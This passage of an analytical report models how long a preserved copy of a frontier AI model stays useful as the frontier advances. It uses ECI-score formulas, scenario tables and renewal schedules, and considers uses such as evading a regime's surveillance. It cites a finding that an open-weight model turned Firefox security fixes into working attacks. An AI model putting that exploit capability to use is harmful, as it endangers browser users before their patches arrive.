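Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating it fully by the end of that year. If that is right, models stored in 2026 will fall just short of being able to automate research, and waiting a year to store a copy would matter more than usual. A leader may also be least willing to release the first models that can do this.

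AI research is largely a task with a fixed standard, so a copy that has crossed the threshold stays above it. Such a copy could help rebuild an AI programme after a regime had imprisoned or hired all the experts, which no earlier model could do alone. Its holder still would not win a race that both sides began together. Even if the leader in the explosive case reached the limits of software after 45 months and then stopped, a holder with 1% of its computing power would need almost 60 years to reach the same limits.

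## Estimating how long a copy stays useful

How long a preserved copy stays useful depends on how fast the frontier advances, what the holder can add to the copy, and how far behind the frontier the copy can fall and still do its job. The estimate here combines all three, using ECI points. It is this reference's own calculation and is only as good as the assumptions listed beside it.

### The gap and the tolerance

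If *t* is the time in years since somebody stored the copy, the gap is

*G*(*t*) = *G*₀ + [*F*(*t*) − *F*(0)] − *H*(*t*).

*G*₀ is the gap on the day of storage, which is zero for a copy of the leader's best model. The bracketed term is the frontier's gain since then, and *H*(*t*) is any gain the holder has added.

The copy stops serving a purpose when the gap passes a tolerance *G*\*, the largest gap at which the copy is still good enough for that purpose. If the frontier gains *g* points a year and the holder adds nothing, a copy that started at the frontier lasts

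*t*\* = *G*\*/*g* years.

One example is a tolerance of 8 points, the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026. A purpose has this tolerance if the best open model of that time was just good enough for it. Another example is 24 points, about the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. By Epoch AI's rough rule that every 5 points doubles the time horizon, the leading model can handle tasks three times as long as the copy can when the gap is 8 points, and 28 times as long when it is 24.

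That conversion may exaggerate the difference in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from ECI scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and the mismatch is growing. If models improve at real work more slowly than the index suggests, a copy can be many points behind the frontier and still be competitive at that work.

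Some purposes allow much less than 8 points, as Kimi K3's results in the simulated network attack suggest.

### A steady pace

At 15 points a year, a copy with a tolerance of 8 points lasts about 6 months, and one with a tolerance of 24 points lasts about 19 months. Epoch AI's newer estimate of 14 points a year would add less than two months to either figure.

Past models give similar results. From September 2024 to November 2025, eight models set new records on the index. According to Epoch AI's scores of 1 September 2026, each took 5 to 11 months to fall 8 points behind, with an average of just over 7 months. This is slightly longer than the formula predicts, partly because a record-setting model is often a little above the trend when it comes out. By 1 September 2026, only the oldest model, o1-mini, had fallen 24 points behind, which took 19 months.

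Epoch AI's straight line was also accurate in a small test. Fitted to models released up to June 2026, it predicted 165.8 points for mid-September, when GPT-6 Astra scored 166. For 1 January 2027 it predicts 170, but the 90% interval for a new record-setting model on that date runs from 166 to 176. After three and a half months, a copy of GPT-6 Astra could therefore be anywhere from level with such a model to 10 points behind it. For a purpose that allows only a small gap, the timing of the next release and the size of its gain matter as much as the average pace.

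### A pace that doubles every year

Suppose instead that the pace starts at *g* and grows continuously at a rate *k*, so that after *t* years it is *g*e^(*kt*). Adding up the frontier's gains gives

*G*(*t*) = (*g*/*k*)(e^(*kt*) − 1),

and the copy reaches its limit after

*t*\* = (1/*k*) ln(1 + *kG*\*/*g*).

If the pace doubles every year, *k* = ln 2, or about 0.69. With *g* = 15, the lifetime for the first purpose falls by one month to about 5 months, and the lifetime for the second falls by six months to about 13 months.

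The difference arises because acceleration takes time to build up. After five months the pace has risen only from 15 to about 20 points a year, so a copy falls too far behind for a holder who needs near parity before acceleration has much effect. After 13 months the pace is almost 32 points a year, so the growing gap quickly uses up the last few points of a large tolerance. Raising the tolerance from 24 to 48 points would add 19 months at a steady pace but only about 7 at this accelerating one.

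GPT-4's record shows the same effect. When it came out, the frontier was gaining about 6 points a year. At that rate, a copy would have stayed useful for 16 months with a tolerance of 8 points and 48 months with a tolerance of 24. It actually stayed useful for 18 and 31 months. Reasoning models arrived just as the 18 months ended, so the faster pace shortened only the longer period.

If the pace instead jumps to 30 points a year on the day of storage, every lifetime halves, including the short ones. This case is worth taking seriously because METR's figure for Anthropic is about 29 points a year, although that figure comes from Anthropic's own version of the index.

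### Adding to the copy and starting behind

A one-time gain of 9 points from post-training has the same effect as raising the tolerance by 9 points. At the steady pace, it extends the copy's useful life by about 7 months for any purpose. If the pace doubles every year, the extension is only 3 to 5 months, because the frontier advances each point in less time.

A hidden lead, by contrast, shortens the time a copy stays useful. If the copy is of a public model and the leader already has a better one in private, part of the tolerance is gone on the first day. SemiAnalysis gives two indications of how large that lead can be. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Claude Fable 5 came out 114 days after Claude Mythos finished training, if Mythos finished in mid-February 2026, as SemiAnalysis assumes. At 15 points a year, these delays are worth about 9 and 5 points. With a tolerance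 of 8 points, the longer delay would leave the copy too far behind from the first day.

An open-weight copy has a similar disadvantage, because it usually starts behind the best released model. If the leading developer also had a better unreleased model, the two gaps would add up.

A copy stays useful for longer if the holder's opponent doesn't use the leader's newest model. Against a police force that is always a year behind the frontier, it lasts exactly 12 months longer than it would against an opponent at the frontier, whether or not the frontier advances at a steady pace.

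### The cases compared

The table gives the number of months until the copy reaches its limit. Unless otherwise stated in the assumptions, the copy starts at the frontier and the holder adds nothing.

| Case | Assumptions | Tolerance of 8 points | Tolerance of 24 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady pace | 15 points a year | 6 | 19 |
| Gradual acceleration | 15 points a year at first, doubling every year | 5 | 13 |
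| Sudden acceleration | 30 points a year from the first day | 3 | 10 |
| Post-training | Steady pace; holder adds 9 points once | 14 | 26 |
| Post-training with gradual acceleration | Pace doubles every year; holder adds 9 points once | 10 | 16 |
| Continuing improvement | Steady pace; holder adds 7 points every year | 12 | 36 |
| Hidden lead | Steady pace; private models are four months ahead | 2 | 15 |
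| Return to the old pace | 6 points a year | 16 | 48 |
| Fading progress | 15 points a year at first, halving every year | 8 | No limit |
| Late stop | 15 points in the first year, then nothing | 6 | No limit |
| Immediate stop | The frontier never moves again | No limit | No limit |

Progress might slow if data ran short, or if automated research hit one of the limits on dividing up the work. If the pace halved every year, the gap would never exceed *g*/*k*, or about 22 points. A copy with a tolerance of 24 points would stay useful indefinitely, even though the leader kept improving.

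If the leader's progress stops, for example because of a war or a chip shortage, the gap between the leader and the copy stays fixed. In the late-stop case, it stays at 15 points. A holder who then gained 9 points through post-training would cut the gap to 6, and the copy would again be good enough for the purpose it had failed six months into the first year. The leader could do the same post-training, so this works only if whatever stopped the leader doesn't also stop the holder.

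### Measured inputs and guesses

The past pace is the best-measured input. The 8-point gap between open and closed models is also measured, but its size depends on the tests. In *How far behind are open models?*, Ihle found a lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks, which would be 10 to 12.5 points at the steady pace.

The 9 points from post-training match DeepSeek's gain between V3 and the May 2025 version of R1, and the holder of a late-2026 model should probably expect less. The length of the hidden lead is partly a guess, because a finished training run doesn't show how good the private model was or what else the developer had.

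The yearly doubling is a guess. To see whether progress had accelerated, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to past results and tested how well each predicted later ones. The curves ranged from one straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models, did best overall, but several accelerating curves also did well, so the data don't determine the growth rate. The estimated lifetimes are not very sensitive to that rate. If the pace doubled every six months instead of every year, they would be about 5 and 10 months.

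Epoch AI also found the acceleration mostly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so a copy used to write political analysis might fall behind more slowly than one used to look for software flaws.

The tolerance changes the answer most, and it is the least certain input. At the steady pace, a copy stays useful for 4 months if the tolerance is 5 points and for more than three years if it is 48. Nobody has published a tolerance for evading a regime's surveillance or defending an opposition's network. A holder could estimate one in advance by giving several older open-weight models the same job against a current model. If a model 10 points behind does the job acceptably and one 20 points behind does not, the tolerance is between 10 and 20 points.

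*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new statistical method for calculating the ECI and its uncertainty. This is another reason to use scores from a single version of the index in such tests.

### Tasks that have no tolerance

For a task with a fixed standard *S*, the copy is good enough whenever

*C* + *H*(*t*) ≥ *S*.

This condition does not depend on the frontier, so falling behind cannot by itself end the copy's usefulness, however large the gap. Applying a tolerance of 24 points to translation would imply that the copy expires after 19 months, when it could go on translating for decades.

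A copy can also be inadequate even if it hasn't fallen behind the frontier. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard the organisation sets for its employees. Someone who stored either of those two models would still need people to do work of that kind.

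Many tasks have a standard that stays fixed until somebody changes it. For example, Epoch AI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. It did this for six Firefox releases, using fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. A preserved copy of GLM-5.3 would keep this ability for as long as that delay existed, and how long that will be cannot be predicted from the frontier's pace.

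### Forecasts of the open–closed lag

The closest published forecasts concern open-weight models as a group.

Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) got its date by fitting a straight line to the lags measured since the summer of 2024 and extending it to zero. Raschka's count of a 93-day lag for that date uses a different index from the same company, but the forecast was clearly too early. SemiAnalysis found that the catch-up time halves with each generation of models, which also implies a shrinking lag, but one that never reaches zero. One more halving would bring the catch-up time to about two and a half to three months, or 3 to 4 points at the steady pace.

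FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting service, expects closed models to stay ahead for most of 2027. It gives a 13% chance that an open-weight model will hold first place on a major index for at least a quarter of the year, and a roughly 35% to 45% chance that one will lead briefly. No open-weight model had held first place outright on these broad indices, and the median leader kept the lead for about seven weeks.

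If FutureSearch is right, 8 points will still be a reasonable figure for the open–closed gap in 2027, though a single strong release could close the gap for a few weeks. A holder who can tolerate a gap well above 8 points could then stay within that limit indefinitely by switching to newer open models. The lifetimes in the table apply to holders who can't switch.

### Storing a new copy at intervals

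A reserve can hold more than one copy. If a programme adds the current frontier model every *R* months, the age of its newest copy rises from zero to *R* and then returns to zero. That age averages *R*/2 however many years the programme runs, whereas a single copy keeps getting older. The table assumes the steady pace and no delay in delivery.

| A new copy every | Average age | Average gap | Largest gap |
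|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 months | 2 points | 4 points |
| 6 months | 3 months | 4 points | 7.5 points |
| 12 months | 6 months | 7.5 points | 15 points |
| Never (one copy kept for five years) | 30 months | 37.5 points | 75 points |

Epoch AI's 8-point average for open-weight models is closer to the first three rows than to the last, because newer open models keep replacing older ones.

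Renewals would probably stop when a regime took control of the developer, which could happen at any point in the cycle. With yearly renewals and a tolerance of 8 points, the newest copy would already be past its limit at that point almost half the time. With renewals every six months, it would always be within the limit, with three to four months left on average. For a tolerance of 24 points, yearly renewals are enough, and the newest copy would have about 13 months left on average.

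A programme could also store every major release. SemiAnalysis calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic together have recently released a model every 51 days on average, compared with every 120 days before that. At the recent rate, the newest copy would on average be less than a month old and about one point behind.

If the pace doubles every year, the interval between copies has to halve every year to keep the gap the same. A programme that stores a copy every six months in 2027 would need one about every six weeks in 2029. Each delivery also needs the developer's cooperation and gives a thief another chance to steal the weights. But if deliveries are regular, the holder learns from a missed one that something may be wrong, while the newest copy is still recent.
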